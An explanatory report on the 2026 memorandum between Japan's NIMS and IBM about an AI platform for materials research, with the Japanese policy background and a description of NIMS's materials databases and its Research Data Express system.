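# The NIMS–IBM agreement on an AI platform for materials research

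## What did NIMS and IBM agree to?

On 1 July 2026, Japan's National Institute for Materials Science (NIMS) and IBM Japan announced that NIMS and IBM had concluded a memorandum of understanding (MOU), a written statement that two parties intend to work together. Their stated aim is a platform for using artificial intelligence in materials science. NIMS would contribute its materials data and research facilities, and IBM would contribute its AI and quantum computing. In the joint release, NIMS (2026) and IBM Japan describe the purpose of the MOU as long-term discussion of future technical studies and joint research. They list three areas for discussion but no project. As of early December 2026, the platform does not exist.

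### The parties

NIMS is Japan's national research institute for materials, based in Tsukuba, north-east of Tokyo. It was formed in April 2001, when a metals institute and an inorganic materials institute merged. The institute's June 2026 brochure, *Fostering paradigm shifts through materials research*, gives a staff of 1,637 and revenue of 36.9 billion yen for the 2025 financial year. Of that revenue, 16.9 billion yen came from its annual operating fund and 11.5 billion from contract research. NIMS also runs one of the world's largest materials databases, which is a large part of its appeal to a computer company.

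IBM Japan is the Japanese subsidiary of the American company IBM. IBM Research – Tokyo, the company's research arm in Japan, opened in 1982 as its fourth research laboratory and its first in Asia, according to IBM Research's *Japan* page. Staff there now work on areas including AI models, quantum computing and semiconductors, and show visiting companies a materials development platform as an example of their work.

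The release includes a photograph of eight people, three from NIMS and five from IBM Japan. Those from NIMS are its president, Kazuhiro Hono; its executive vice president, Masayuki Takeuchi; and Masahiko Demura, who heads the division for technology development and shared facilities. The IBM group includes Takeshi Fukuda, the executive who directs the Tokyo laboratory, and two of its researchers, Michiharu Kudo and Seiji Takeda. The other two work in business development and strategic alliances, so IBM's interest is presumably commercial as well as scientific.

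It is unclear who signed the agreement, because the caption gives only names and posts. The release gives no signing date either, and the agreement may not have been signed on 1 July. For example, the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), another Japanese national institute, signed an MOU on quantum computing with IBM on 10 May 2024 and announced it on 17 June (AIST, 2024). AIST also identified its partner as International Business Machines Corporation, the American parent. In the NIMS case, IBM Japan's name is at the head of the release, but the text refers only to "IBM".

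### Why finding a material is slow

A useful material needs the right combination of composition (which elements, in what proportions), structure (how the atoms and crystals are arranged), processing (how it is melted, cooled, pressed or heated) and properties. Changing one usually affects the others. For example, older jet engine alloys began to fail at about 720°C, and NIMS developed alloys that withstand much higher temperatures. These are single-crystalline, so the whole part is one continuous crystal. The same mixture of metals cast in the ordinary way would form many small crystals, making it weaker at high temperatures because hot metal tends to give way along the boundaries between crystals.

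The number of candidates is also very large. A chemist who wants to mix five of 80 usable elements can choose the five in about 24 million ways. If the proportions vary in steps of 5 per cent, each choice allows 3,876 mixtures, which makes about 93 billion recipes in all. Varying the temperature would add more. Researchers can make and measure only a tiny share of these, and have traditionally relied on theory, experience and luck to decide which ones to try.

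Developing a material for practical use can take decades after its discovery. In 1988, one of the two institutes that later became NIMS discovered a bismuth-based superconductor, which loses all electrical resistance when cooled to a little over 100 kelvin (about −173°C). It could make power cables without resistance possible. Thirty-eight years later, NIMS reports that the superconductor is still being tested for practical use. IBM Research says on its *Materials Discovery* page that coming up with a new material takes over ten years. IBM has an interest in a high figure because it sells tools to shorten that time, but the superconductor suggests that the figure is not inflated.

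Computers can help by ruling out candidates. If a program predicts a property well enough, the laboratory only needs to make the few candidates that the program ranks highest. The technologies in the agreement either do this in different ways or speed up the steps around it.

### The technologies in the agreement

A foundation model is trained on a large body of unlabelled data and then adapted to particular tasks with little labelled data. Older machine learning for materials needed a measured value for every training example, such as a polymer's melting point. Takeda's slides for a Japanese government panel, *AI基盤モデルとエージェントによる材料化学産業のR&D改革* (武田, 2025), describe the two steps that replace this. Developers first train the model on structures alone, typically by hiding part of a structure and having the model fill it in, so that it learns the regular patterns of chemistry. They then adjust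 it for one task with a small set of measured examples. For ChemBERTa, one of the models in the slides, the first step used 77 million molecules. IBM has a family of such models called FM4M.

A large language model (LLM) is a model trained on large amounts of text that can process and generate text. It is the kind of foundation model most people have encountered, through chatbots. LLMs are useful in materials research because much of what is known about materials is in the prose of papers and patents, where a database query cannot retrieve it. For example, an LLM can extract an alloy's heating schedule from a thirty-year-old article.

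An agent is an AI system that plans a task and carries it out by calling tools such as databases, models or instruments. Takeda describes a central LLM that repeatedly plans, acts, evaluates the outcome and improves the plan. His example is ChemCrow, a 2024 system. When told to synthesise an insect repellent, it searched the literature, chose the compound DEET, planned a synthesis route and sent it to a robot. Japanese universities also build such systems. In December 2025, researchers at the University of Tokyo announced MatAgent, an LLM-based system that suggests new inorganic materials, in *Large language models unleash AI's potential for autonomous and explainable materials discovery* (2025).

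A quantum computer works with qubits, physical systems that obey quantum mechanics. Writing down the joint state of *n* qubits takes 2ⁿ numbers, so 50 qubits need about a quadrillion. An exact description of the electrons in a material likewise soon becomes too large for any ordinary computer, so chemists rely on approximations that work well for many materials and poorly for some. A quantum computer could in principle represent the electrons directly, but a measurement returns only a small sample of the information in its state, so any gain depends on a clever algorithm. The University of Tokyo's *UTokyo advances quantum computing in Japan with IBM partnership* (2021) describes the machines' strength more loosely, as calculating equations with many complex combinations, and lists new materials among the hoped-for uses.

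### The release, clause by clause

The headline describes a firmer agreement than the body text does. According to the headline, NIMS and IBM have agreed to collaborate on building a next-generation materials research platform with generative AI. According to the body, they have concluded an MOU towards a collaboration, which in turn aims at a platform. The MOU's stated purpose is to discuss, from a long-term point of view, possible technical studies and joint research and development.

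In a short background paragraph, the parties write that research data are growing more complex and that the field needs new technology to integrate data, make research more efficient and shorten the path from discovery to practical use. They give no figures for these claims.

Then come the three areas, under a heading that translates as "main areas to consider":

- applying advanced AI (foundation models, LLMs and agents) and mathematical algorithms to materials;
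- exploring whether quantum computing has uses in materials research;
- building a research platform for materials science by integrating data and preparing infrastructure.

The wording differs from one area to the next. The parties write of applying AI, which implies that they already consider the tools useful. For quantum computing, they write only of exploring the possibility of application, so they could fulfill that clause even if they found no use for it. The third area is the closest to the platform in the headline, but also the vaguest. The parties don't specify which data they would integrate, with what, or on whose computers. NIMS holds a great deal of data on varying terms, and IBM has its own models and databases, so the clause could cover anything from a shared login to a jointly trained model.

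The sentence after the list contains the firmest verb in the document. Based on these discussions, NIMS and IBM "will carry out" the drawing up of concepts for specific projects, which commits them to planning the projects but not to running them.

Two longer paragraphs describe what each side already does. NIMS cites its data centre for materials (MDPF), several databases, and its work on autonomous experiments, in which software chooses an experiment, machines run it, and the result guides the next choice. It expects IBM's computing to speed up its progress towards "AI for Materials", which a footnote defines as a new kind of research platform that joins AI, data and autonomous experiments to create innovative materials. IBM cites IBM Material DX, a service for materials developers that it announced in 2025. All of this existing work predates the MOU, and the databases and the service are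 not parts of a new joint system.

NIMS and IBM will also consider ways to expand cooperation with leading Japanese research groups in AI and quantum algorithms, drawing on IBM's long-standing research partnerships. They name no groups and commit only to considering the expansion. IBM does have such ties. It signed a quantum partnership with the University of Tokyo in December 2019, and in July 2020 it launched a research group with Japanese industry whose members included Toshiba and Hitachi, as reported in The Star's *IBM partners with Japanese business academia in quantum computing* (2020). Members got access over the internet to IBM's quantum computers in the United States, and IBM planned to install a machine in Japan the following year. A NIMS project could conceivably use this network.

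The short release uses the Japanese word *kentō* (検討), meaning to consider or examine, four times. Most of its other verbs are similar, such as "explore", "discuss" and "pursue opportunities". These are statements of intent, and it is hard to say what would count as breaking them. NIMS and IBM could honour nearly every sentence by holding meetings and writing a project outline. This is normal for an MOU and no sign of bad faith, but it means the release is evidence of interest, not of work in progress.

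### What the release leaves out

Several things that a reader would want to know are missing.

- Money. There is no sum, and no statement of who would pay for what. Contract research already brings NIMS almost a third of its revenue, so a paid project with IBM would be ordinary business for it. Whether the parties have one in mind is anyone's guess.
- Duration. "Long-term" is the only indication.
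- Staff. The release gives no number of researchers, no team and no place of work.
- Exclusivity. Either side might or might not be free to do the same with others. An exclusive deal seems unlikely, given the clause about other Japanese groups. IBM also has other partners for its materials AI, among them the chemical company JSR and the cosmetics company L'Oréal, both of which Takeda lists.
- Ownership of results. A joint project might produce a new material, a trained model or a cleaned-up dataset, and each raises its own question of who owns it. This matters to NIMS, which in the 2023 financial year earned more patent revenue per 100 researchers than any other Japanese research organisation, by the figures in NIMS's brochure.
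- Use of data. The parties speak of combining NIMS's data with IBM's technology, but do not state whether IBM may train its models on those data, or whether it could then offer the models to customers.
- Projects. There is no class of material, no target property and no test of success.

The MOU itself may cover some of these points, since NIMS and IBM published a release about it but not its text. NIMS used firmer words for a comprehensive collaboration agreement it concluded with Kyoto University four weeks earlier, on 4 June 2026. Part of the stated aim of that agreement was concrete cooperation in research and development and in training people (NIMS, 2026).

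### How an MOU differs from a joint research contract

In a joint research contract, the parties define the research question, divide the tasks, fix who pays, and agree on confidentiality, publication, patents and an end date. If one side fails to deliver, the other has a claim against it. An MOU normally comes earlier. It records that the two organisations wish to cooperate and in which fields, and it authorises their staff to start talks. Some MOUs contain a binding clause or two, most often on confidentiality, but the research itself usually needs a separate contract.

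Public institutes sign many MOUs. AIST's list of its comprehensive MOUs shows the usual form. Its entry for Taiwan's Industrial Technology Research Institute covers areas of mutual interest such as nanotechnology, electronics, materials and chemistry, and metrology, and runs for five years, from July 2021 to July 2026. An entry for Mongolia has no end date. NIMS also signed MOUs with the French research organisation CNRS, Ruhr University Bochum, IIT Delhi and others in the two years before the IBM release, according to its *News Academic collaboration* list. Most of these partners are universities and institutes abroad, so IBM, a company, is an unusual partner.

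NIMS often goes further with companies, running named joint centres with the chemical company Denka, L'Oréal, the builder Taisei and others. The NIMS brochure describes these centres as part of a continuous collaboration based on a medium-to-long-term roadmap. The July release does not mention a "NIMS–IBM centre", although one would fit this pattern.

IBM has recently signed firmer agreements on materials than its agreement with NIMS to hold talks. In November 2025 JSR (2025) announced that it and IBM had agreed to launch a joint research programme on AI for the chemical industry. They will extend a foundation model for materials and develop a data platform that uses generative AI, which is close to what NIMS and IBM are now discussing. Nitto, a Japanese maker of industrial materials, signed a joint development agreement with IBM on a narrow subject, new polymers for packaging advanced chips.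 In March 2026 IBM and the American equipment maker Lam Research made a five-year agreement with a list of work items, including new materials and processes for printing finer circuits, according to Electronics360's *IBM, Lam Research to collaborate on future logic materials and processes* (2026).

IBM can therefore commit to a project when it has a defined problem and a partner with a product to improve. NIMS differs from such a partner because it serves a whole field and holds data that come partly from other institutions. A period of discussion before any contract may reflect that difference, or it may mean that the two sides have not yet found a project they both want. The release is consistent with both explanations.

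### Since July 2026

As of early December 2026, web and news searches in English and Japanese found no project, contract or further statement from NIMS and IBM, and no press coverage of the MOU. The news column on NIMS's English website has three items between 28 August and 25 November: an award for battery research, a cooperation memorandum with a Korean research council, and agreements with two Vietnamese national universities. IBM's *Research and innovation press releases* for late August 2026 include nothing with NIMS. These checks did not cover IBM Japan's Japanese-language newsroom, where a small follow-up could have appeared.

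IBM Japan has continued to make agreements of this type. On 7 October it announced a basic agreement with the telecoms company NTT Docomo Business on the governance of AI agents, which means tracking and auditing how firms use them. According to クラウド Watch's *NTTドコモビジネスと日本IBM、企業が安心してAIを活用するためのAIガバナンス領域で協業* (2026), the two companies are moving ahead with *kentō*, a word used throughout the NIMS release.

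Five months without news is weak evidence either way. The best precedent is IBM's partnership with the University of Tokyo. The partners signed in December 2019, opened a joint laboratory in June 2020, and were launching joint research on a commercial quantum computer by July 2021. On that schedule, NIMS and IBM would take a first concrete step around the turn of the year. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the Tokyo partners aimed to make Japan a leader in quantum computing and had a quantum computer on the way.

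## Why did the two sides want an agreement in 2026?

NIMS and IBM announced their MOU 19 days after a government expert council recommended that Japan develop materials ten times faster, with NIMS as one of two hubs of the effort. In the release, NIMS and IBM do not cite the council or any government strategy, or explain the timing, but they do use the government's term for such work, "AI for Materials". The evidence that policy led to the agreement is therefore circumstantial. Still, the policy explains much of what NIMS needed by mid-2026 and what IBM could hope to sell.

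### From the 2021 strategy to "AI for Materials"

In April 2021 the Japanese government adopted a strategy for materials, adding to its existing strategies for AI, biotechnology, quantum technology and the environment. The Cabinet Office's *Materials Innovation Strategy* (2021) outlines it. MEXT, the science ministry, lists the strategy's three basic policies in *マテリアル革新力強化戦略の概要* (2024): getting new materials into use quickly, building infrastructure for data-driven research, and making growth sustainable.

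The second policy gave NIMS its present position. From the 2021 financial year, the ministry built the Materials DX Platform (DX stands for digital transformation). Universities and institutes with shared instruments produce data, NIMS stores it, and a set of research projects uses it.

By 2025 the government's advisers were worried about Japan's shrinking presence in international journals and conferences, the falling number of young researchers and students choosing the field, and how little use was made of the data already collected. They listed these concerns in a proposal of 31 March, the Cabinet Office's *知のバリューチェーンの構築を通じたマテリアル革新力の一層の強化に向けて* (2025). On 4 June the government revised its materials strategy, the Cabinet Office's *マテリアル革新力強化戦略* (2025). Its stated goal is for Japan to "keep winning" in materials, and it is built around a "knowledge value chain", in which universities, institutes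 and companies pass knowledge along until it becomes a product.

The AI part of this policy is called "AI for Materials". The government promised in its November 2025 economic package to promote it, according to MEXT's *ナノテクノロジー・材料科学技術分野における政策動向について* (2026). For the 2026 financial year, the ministry then added a fourth function, "accelerate", to the platform's three of producing, storing and using data. This function consists of developing foundation models, AI agents and AI-driven laboratories. Foundation models and AI agents are also in the first area of the MOU, and AI-driven laboratories are close to NIMS's own work on autonomous experiments.

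### The economic case

Materials such as metals and plastics made up 22 per cent of Japan's exports in 2024, about 24 trillion yen. That figure comes from a briefing of 16 July 2026, the Cabinet Office's *マテリアル革新力強化戦略推進方策〈提言〉について* (2026). Japan's position is strongest in products that few people outside the industry have heard of. The expert council gives these world shares in its recommendations, the Cabinet Office's *マテリアル革新力強化戦略推進方策〈提言〉* (2026):

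- 48 per cent of semiconductor materials, the chemicals and wafers from which factories make chips;
- over 50 per cent of multilayer ceramic capacitors, tiny parts that steady the voltage in phones, cars and servers;
- over 50 per cent of carbon fibre;
- about 40 per cent of the ceramics that resist heat and corrosion in power stations.

Demand for the first two should grow with AI, because data centres need large numbers of chips and capacitors. The council expects the semiconductor market to reach about 190 trillion yen by 2035.

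These shares reflect research done decades ago, so they are compatible with a decline in research today. IBM's Seiji Takeda gave the council the most specific figure for that decline, saying that Japan's papers among the most cited 10 per cent in materials science fell by 23 per cent in ten years. He lists the figure under a falling share of papers, so it may measure Japan's share of the world total. If so, part of the fall could come from growth elsewhere, above all in China, rather than from weaker work in Japan. The science ministry also writes that Japanese academic research has declined in relative terms, which supports the direction of Takeda's figure but not its size.

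### What the council recommended on 12 June 2026

The council has 13 members, including executives from Toyota, Nippon Steel and Kyocera, and its chair comes from the chemical company Asahi Kasei. They define "keep winning" as Japan earning foreign currency by exporting parts and materials that others cannot do without, and remaining a recognised leader in basic research. Japan would do this through AI for Materials, which should make development ten times as fast.

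#### A shared centre

The main proposal is a centre for AI-driven materials development. It would strengthen NIMS and AIST, the national institute for industrial technology, as hubs and connect them to companies, universities and other institutes. The centre would develop large AI models and AI-driven laboratory systems, and run a "data factory" to collect the calculations and measurements the models need. It would also have secure premises where outside researchers could work.

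The council wants companies to pay for much of this. In the long run, they would pay an annual membership fee to share the centre's AI models, basic data and robotic laboratories. They could then adapt the shared models privately with their own data. First, the government would invite interested companies to join a feasibility study, with materials for data centres as one possible theme. The centre, like the NIMS–IBM platform, is still a plan, and the council does not mention IBM as a supplier or member.

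Some members had doubts about the draft when they reviewed it in writing in late May. According to the Cabinet Office's *マテリアル戦略有識者会議 第16回議事要旨* (2026), one wrote that private companies would invest only if they could expect results. This member wanted the council to measure success by how much data was gathered on unexplored materials and whether the new approach had produced even one model case. Another wanted a role for RIKEN, Japan's large general research institute. A third suggested cheaper services or tax relief for companies that supply data. The first member's concern seems the most serious, because a company has little reason to pay a yearly fee for a method that has yet to produce a material it can sell. The final timetable has milestones for funding, facilities and working systems, but none for a new material.

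#### Thirty thousand people a year

The council also wants Japan to be able to train 30,000 people a year to use AI for materials. They would be the roughly 17,000 people who finish a master's or doctoral degree in a materials subject each year and 13,000 people already in work.

The levels take their names from the crafts. About 28,000 people a year would become "apprentices", able to record machine-readable data and notice when an AI result looks wrong. Another 2,000 would be able to run a whole AI-driven project alone, and a few hundred would become master builders (*tōryō*), who design such work for others. NIMS and AIST would help train the upper levels. The council hopes that within five years the skills will be so common that nobody needs the term "materials AI talent".

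Most of the plan is to teach AI to materials specialists. In December, Takeda had told the council that, in his experience, teaching materials science to AI specialists succeeds more often. He added that the choice depends on the job, because materials scientists can quickly learn to use existing AI, but building agents is different. The speaker from Microsoft thought that materials science was the harder subject and that it was often quicker for materials experts to learn AI.

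#### The timetable

The council drew up its timetable as a proposal to the ministries, which control the budgets. Japanese financial years begin in April.

| Financial year | Planned result |
|---|---|
| 2026 | Ministries have a joint system for reducing dependence on scarce resources |
| 2027 | A published definition of AI skills for materials is in use; a database for teaching is running |
| 2028 | Students can take the courses online; industry bodies begin to promote them |
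| 2030 | The centre has substantial public and private funding and is known abroad; new secure research facilities open; Japan can train 30,000 people a year and has proposed several international standards |

The council describes the centre's funding as "substantial" but gives no amount, so the government could declare that target met at almost any level of funding.

#### What "ten times faster" means

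The council does not give a baseline for the tenfold target or specify which stages of development it covers. In its July briefing, the Cabinet Office puts the traditional path from research to use at about 20 years and envisions mass production within "just a few years". A literal tenfold speedup would cut 20 years to two.

That would be extremely hard with AI alone. Suppose the search for a material takes five of the 20 years. Even if AI made the search instant, 15 years would remain for scaling up production, testing safety and durability, and persuading customers to switch. Making the whole process ten times shorter would require similar cuts to every long stage. Testing ten times as many candidates per month is much more plausible, and an institute like NIMS could show that gain within a few years.

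When the ministry offered funding for the target, it used softer wording, asking for an AI-driven development system with the "potential" for tenfold speed within three years. A team could meet that requirement with a convincing demonstration, without producing a finished material.

### Takeda's case to the council

Takeda spoke to the council on 8 December 2025, at the meeting that set up the task forces for the recommendations. Takeda asked whether Japan was heading for a "materials defeat" by 2030, using the Japanese word for losing a war. Speakers from Microsoft and Matlantis, a Japanese company that sells AI-based materials simulation, also presented.

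Takeda argued that Japanese materials companies' reliance on the skill of experienced staff, once a strength, had become a weakness. That skill is slow to pass on, is lost when people retire and sometimes comes with a resistance to AI. Meanwhile, other countries were spending heavily on digital technology. Takeda put American support for semiconductors at 52.7 billion dollars and Chinese support for quantum technology at 15.3 billion.

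He drew three conclusions. The first was that senior management should make the decisions about adopting AI and quantum computing, and should invest boldly in processors and training. He argued that when the initiative comes from the laboratory, people get stuck comparing the accuracy of tools on single tasks and the project stalls. Many corporate AI projects do fail this way. But the argument is also convenient for a company that sells large systems to senior managers, and comparing accuracy on a real task is one of the few ways a buyer can tell whether a tool works.

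Second, Takeda proposed that Japan use public money to build databases and foundation models as a strategic resource, and keep them as open as possible. Companies and universities would keep their own know-how closed. He did not ask for a single national model, since different models are good at different things.

Third, he wanted Japan to train people who can lead international projects. In his view, Japanese experts are strong on individual technologies but weak at presenting the larger story.

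According to the Cabinet Office's *マテリアル戦略有識者会議（第１３回）議事要旨* (2025), council members asked how anyone would earn money from a shared model. IBM answered that the common base would be shared property and that its own business lay in helping customers build specialised models on top. Members also heard that the shared part would need state support to keep running. Takeda's second proposal therefore makes commercial sense for IBM, because public money would pay for the layer that is hard to charge for and IBM could compete for the paid work above it. The proposal may still be good policy, since many companies would benefit from a shared model but no single one has much reason to pay for it.

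Much of what Takeda asked for resembles the June recommendations, which include shared models, private adaptation by companies and even a mention of "narrative" ability. It is hard to tell how far he influenced them, because several speakers and members made similar points. Takeda also put quantum computing beside AI in his first conclusion, but the council recommended no measures on it. The quantum clause in the MOU therefore probably reflects IBM's own business more than the council's recommendations.

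### Who sat where

Three of the eight people photographed in the NIMS–IBM release had formal roles in preparing the recommendations. Kazuhiro Hono, the president of NIMS, was on the council. Masahiko Demura of NIMS sat on its task force for AI talent and data, and Takeda on the one for international strategy. The minutes list Hono and Takeda as present at the 8 December meeting, which people could attend in person or online.

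So Hono had heard IBM's proposals almost seven months before the release, and all three men worked on the same set of recommendations. The records contain no evidence that they discussed an agreement there, or that the council favoured IBM. Demura and Takeda were on different task forces, and Demura's included Akiko Segawa of Matlantis, which competes with IBM for some customers. In a field this small, the head of the national institute and a senior researcher at a large supplier would probably have known of each other's work anyway.

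Another NIMS researcher, Ryo Tamura, belonged to the third task force, on research and development. In March 2026 he gave the council a presentation on NIMO, software that coordinates the machines in an autonomous laboratory. NIMS and AIST, the two institutes that would become the hubs, thus each had someone on the council and on two of the three task forces.

### The money and NIMS's assigned role

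After the MOU, the recommendations became government policy. On 14 July 2026 the cabinet adopted an annual innovation strategy that includes the tenfold target and calls for strengthening NIMS and AIST as hubs linking industry, universities and government. The science ministry (MEXT) quotes the strategy in its 31 July paper, *今後のマテリアル関連施策における取組の方向性について* (2026), which also describes what the ministry expects of NIMS.

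The ministry calls NIMS the core of Japanese materials research. It says NIMS should produce important technologies, attract and train good researchers, and work with companies to put its results into use. Each year, NIMS already runs 210 joint research projects and receives 1.56 billion yen in private funding. The ministry also wants a new high-security building at NIMS, where people from universities and companies could work on technologies that matter for national security, some of which have both civilian and military uses.

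The regular budget has not grown to match. The ministry's materials package for the 2026 financial year is 18.1 billion yen, down from 18.3 billion the year before. A supplementary budget adds 4.5 billion. About 14.5 billion of the regular sum is for NIMS, but most of that supports the institute in general. Its data centre gets 820 million yen, the same as in 2025.

The new money is in a competitive programme called ARiSE ("AI to Redesign Scientific Exploration"), which has 32 billion yen for all fields of science and runs until the 2028 financial year. For materials, the ministry planned two projects of about 3 billion yen each and four of about 1 billion each, about 10 billion in all. According to the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), which runs the programme, the four smaller projects are to develop models and agents for particular materials, with international benchmarks, and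 to try making promising candidates.

JST announced the results on 29 September. According to its *AI for Science革新的研究推進事業（ARiSE） 新規採択課題の決定について* (2026), the four smaller grants drew 22 applications, while the two largest drew only one and three. It seems that few groups in Japan could put together a project of that size. The call had closed on 30 June, the day before the NIMS–IBM release, but nothing in the release connects the agreement to the call.

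The Cabinet Office compares Japan's 10 billion yen with about 48 billion for the American Genesis Mission, 22 billion for a Canadian group of automated laboratories and 16 billion for a British materials centre. The comparison is rough, since the American programme is for all of science and the sums cover different periods. Still, Japan's sum is the smallest of the four, and the country is aiming for a tenfold gain.

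### What each side stood to gain

Neither party has published its reasons beyond the general phrases in the release, so what follows is inference from their circumstances.

NIMS most likely wanted computing power and models. In January the ministry had described Japan's computing resources for AI in science as "overwhelmingly" insufficient, its AI specialists as too few and its AI research as weak, but it counted high-quality data among the country's strengths. NIMS fits that description well, since it has the data and the laboratories. By June the council also wanted it to help develop large AI models, which would be difficult to train from scratch on a flat data budget. IBM already had models, people who build them and machines to run them on. An MOU was also a cheap way to find out whether these resources were useful.

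The obvious attraction for IBM is data. Adapting a foundation model to a real task takes measured values, which are expensive to produce, and NIMS has spent decades collecting them. Whether IBM could use them for training depends on terms the two sides have not announced.

NIMS was also attractive to IBM as a reference customer. If the national institute for materials used IBM's tools, IBM could point to it when selling to Japanese chemical and steel companies. National institutes are also good customers themselves. IBM told the council in December that it had similar numbers of corporate and academic customers for its materials AI, but that most of its large infrastructure contracts were with national research institutes.

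If the government builds the planned centre around NIMS and AIST, it will need suppliers of computers, models and agents. IBM now has an MOU with each of the two hubs, although the one with AIST concerns quantum hardware and its supply chain and predates the plan by two years. Joining the discussions early could also help IBM later, even though public contracts of this size normally go to open tender.

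The same policy could also limit what IBM gets. The Cabinet Office's *マテリアル戦略有識者会議（第１４回）議事要旨* (2026) records that a member asked at the council's March meeting whether Japan needed its own software for running autonomous laboratories, and was told that it did. The ministry also wants "strategic autonomy" in AI for science, and secure premises at NIMS for sensitive work. An American supplier fits the council's call for joint research with the United States better than it fits those aims. One good answer to this concern is that IBM has released the main parts of its materials models openly, so NIMS could keep running those parts if the partnership ended.

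## What data does NIMS hold, and on what terms can it be used?

NIMS holds databases of finished results, built up over many years, and more than four million files from laboratory instruments across Japan. Researchers in Japan can use much of this material, usually under conditions. Some databases are free only to view, others cost money, and new instrument data can stay private for two to three years. A 2023 licence lets Japanese companies train AI models on the instrument data and sell the models. NIMS and IBM have not announced which data IBM may use, or on what terms.

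The data centre, MDPF, began as a platform for NIMS's own researchers. According to NIMS (2025), it grew into the foundation of the national Materials DX Platform, and NIMS alone runs it. Its services include MatNavi, which is a large collection of databases, and RDE (Research Data Express), which collects raw instrument files and turns them into structured data.

### Three layers of data

On 22 May 2026 Masahiko Demura of NIMS described the holdings to a MEXT working group on research data. He divides them into three layers. Reference data are systematic measurements and calculations of high quality. Data from papers cover a wider range of materials, but depend on what the original authors chose to report. Working data come directly from daily research and are the most varied. The main databases had these contents on 31 March 2026:

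| Database | Layer | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Kinzoku (metals) | Reference | 158,380 property values for about 500 metals |
| AtomWork-Adv (inorganic materials) | Papers | 409,723 crystal structures, 568,195 property values, 49,650 phase diagrams |
| PoLyInfo (polymers) | Papers | 31,160 polymers, 568,950 property values |
| Starrydata (material properties) | Papers | Over 104,000 samples, 205,000 plots |
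| RDE (instrument data) | Working | 4,112,336 files |

Kinzoku covers a narrow range of materials in depth, with over 300 values per metal on average, against about 18 per polymer in PoLyInfo. Its values include creep, the slow stretching of hot metal under load, and fatigue, the damage that builds up under repeated loading. AtomWork-Adv is much broader and includes crystal structures, which give the positions of the atoms, and phase diagrams, which map the forms of a material that are stable at each composition and temperature. Specialists select the data for AtomWork-Adv and PoLyInfo from published papers, a job that language models could partly take over.

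NIMS also has smaller specialized collections, such as 26,321 records on superconductors and 5,362 battery materials. The reference layer also includes calculations, such as the electronic structure of 51,373 Heusler alloys, a family of compounds with useful magnetic properties. NIMS plans to enlarge this layer with autonomous experiments.

RDE grows fastest because researchers add data to it as they work. Much of its content comes from ARIM, a government programme that shares advanced instruments, and the data they produce, across 26 institutions. By March, 1,030 of these instruments could supply data in a form RDE can structure, and the system had 5,956 users. The file count makes RDE look larger than it is, because one measurement produces several files. Demura also reports 2,805,703 data items but does not define an item.

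### From an instrument to a stored dataset

Instrument makers use their own file formats, and laboratories use different words for the same quantity. Researchers therefore spend a lot of time converting files and adding labels, which can make them reluctant to share data, according to *Building the data infrastructure for next-generation materials science* (STAM Methods, 2026).

RDE automates most of this work through "dataset templates". Each template defines a format for the data and includes a program that converts the data to it. Fujima, Yoshikawa and colleagues explain in *Research Data Express* (2025) that the program combines the raw file with the conditions the researcher typed in. It then extracts the metadata (facts about the sample and the measurement), translates them into terms common to the field, and draws graphs. It can also calculate values for machine learning.

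Demura illustrates this with a magnetic film of iron–platinum and magnesium oxide, using material from his NIMS colleague Yukiko Takahashi. The researcher starts with a form that serves as an electronic laboratory notebook. It has fields for the substrate, vacuum quality and gas type, and for the temperature, gas pressure, electrical power, deposition rate, time and thickness of the layers. These are the settings for sputtering, in which charged gas particles knock atoms off a block of source material and the atoms settle on the substrate as a film.

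X-ray diffraction then shows the film's crystal structure, an electron microscope shows its fine structure, and two kinds of magnetometer measure its magnetism. One magnetometer vibrates the film in a magnetic field and records how strongly it is magnetised as the field changes. The raw file from this instrument is essentially a long list of paired numbers.

Once the file reaches RDE, the template's program plots the magnetisation curve and calculates the coercivity, the remanence and the maximum magnetic flux density from it. Coercivity is the reverse field that cancels the magnetisation, and remanence is the flux density that remains when the field returns to zero. RDE stores these values with the raw file and links them to the deposition settings and the other measurements.

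That link makes the record useful as a training example for AI, because it shows which settings led to a given coercivity. A coercivity without its recipe gives a model no information about how to make a better film.

On disk, a simple record is a small folder. In an example for developers, NIMS starts with one data file and a completed form, which RDE calls an invoice. After processing, the folder also contains:

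- a copy of the raw file;
- the measurements as a CSV table, a plain-text format that almost any program can read;
- a main graph and a second one on a logarithmic scale;
- a log of the processing.

Two more files contain the template's rules. NIMS uses one to generate the entry form and check what people type, and the other defines the metadata. Researchers must still enter by hand any metadata that the instrument's file lacks, according to NIMS's *RDE Operating Guide*. For the magnetic film, this probably includes much of the recipe, because a magnetometer doesn't record how the sample was made.

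### Why failed experiments matter

Papers mostly report what worked. RDE's working data include failures, and Demura presents this as an advantage over data from the literature.

Suppose a group grows the same film at 400, 500, 600 and 700°C, finds high coercivity only at 600°C, and publishes only that result. A model trained on the paper has one data point and no evidence that 700°C would be worse. With all four points, the model can estimate where the useful range begins and ends. A model trained only on successes may also predict success for nearly everything, which would make it useless for ruling out candidates.

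A failed experiment is informative only if the record shows why it failed. The 700°C film may have been poor because of the heat or because the vacuum chamber leaked. If the chamber leaked and nobody recorded the vacuum, the model would wrongly learn to avoid 700°C. The form for the magnetic film has a field for the vacuum, but someone still has to fill it in correctly.

RDE probably reduces the bias towards successful results without removing it. On its page *データ共用について Data Sharing*, ARIM describes registration as required but addresses its instructions to users who have agreed to provide data, so some groups may keep their results out. MEXT states that the shared data include failures but does not say how many.

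### Other obstacles to machine learning

The data cover only a tiny part of what is possible. Even if every crystal structure in AtomWork-Adv had a different five-element recipe, the database would cover only one in 227,000 of the 93 billion possible recipes. The known materials also cluster around those that researchers already found interesting. Demura told the working group that few data match any given target directly, and proposed a materials foundation model to estimate properties in the gaps. Its estimates should be least reliable for radically new materials, which are furthest from the known ones.

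Papers also report measurements under different conditions. One may give a battery electrolyte's conductivity at 25°C and another at 60°C, while a third may not mention the temperature. According to Tohoku University's *DigBat* (2026), published data on solid electrolytes are scattered and vary widely in format and completeness, which makes them hard to compare or use directly for machine learning. A larger database does not help if the papers never reported the conditions.

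RDE has a similar problem because its templates are flexible. NIMS's *RDE system and data structuring features paper published on STAM Methods* (2026) explains that the templates standardise how a laboratory defines its format, but not the format itself. By January 2026, RDE had more than 1,900 templates and 16,000 datasets, according to STAM Methods, or roughly eight datasets per template. The flexibility has probably helped RDE spread, since laboratories can join without changing how they work. But two laboratories can describe the same heating step differently, and someone must match the descriptions before a model can learn from both.

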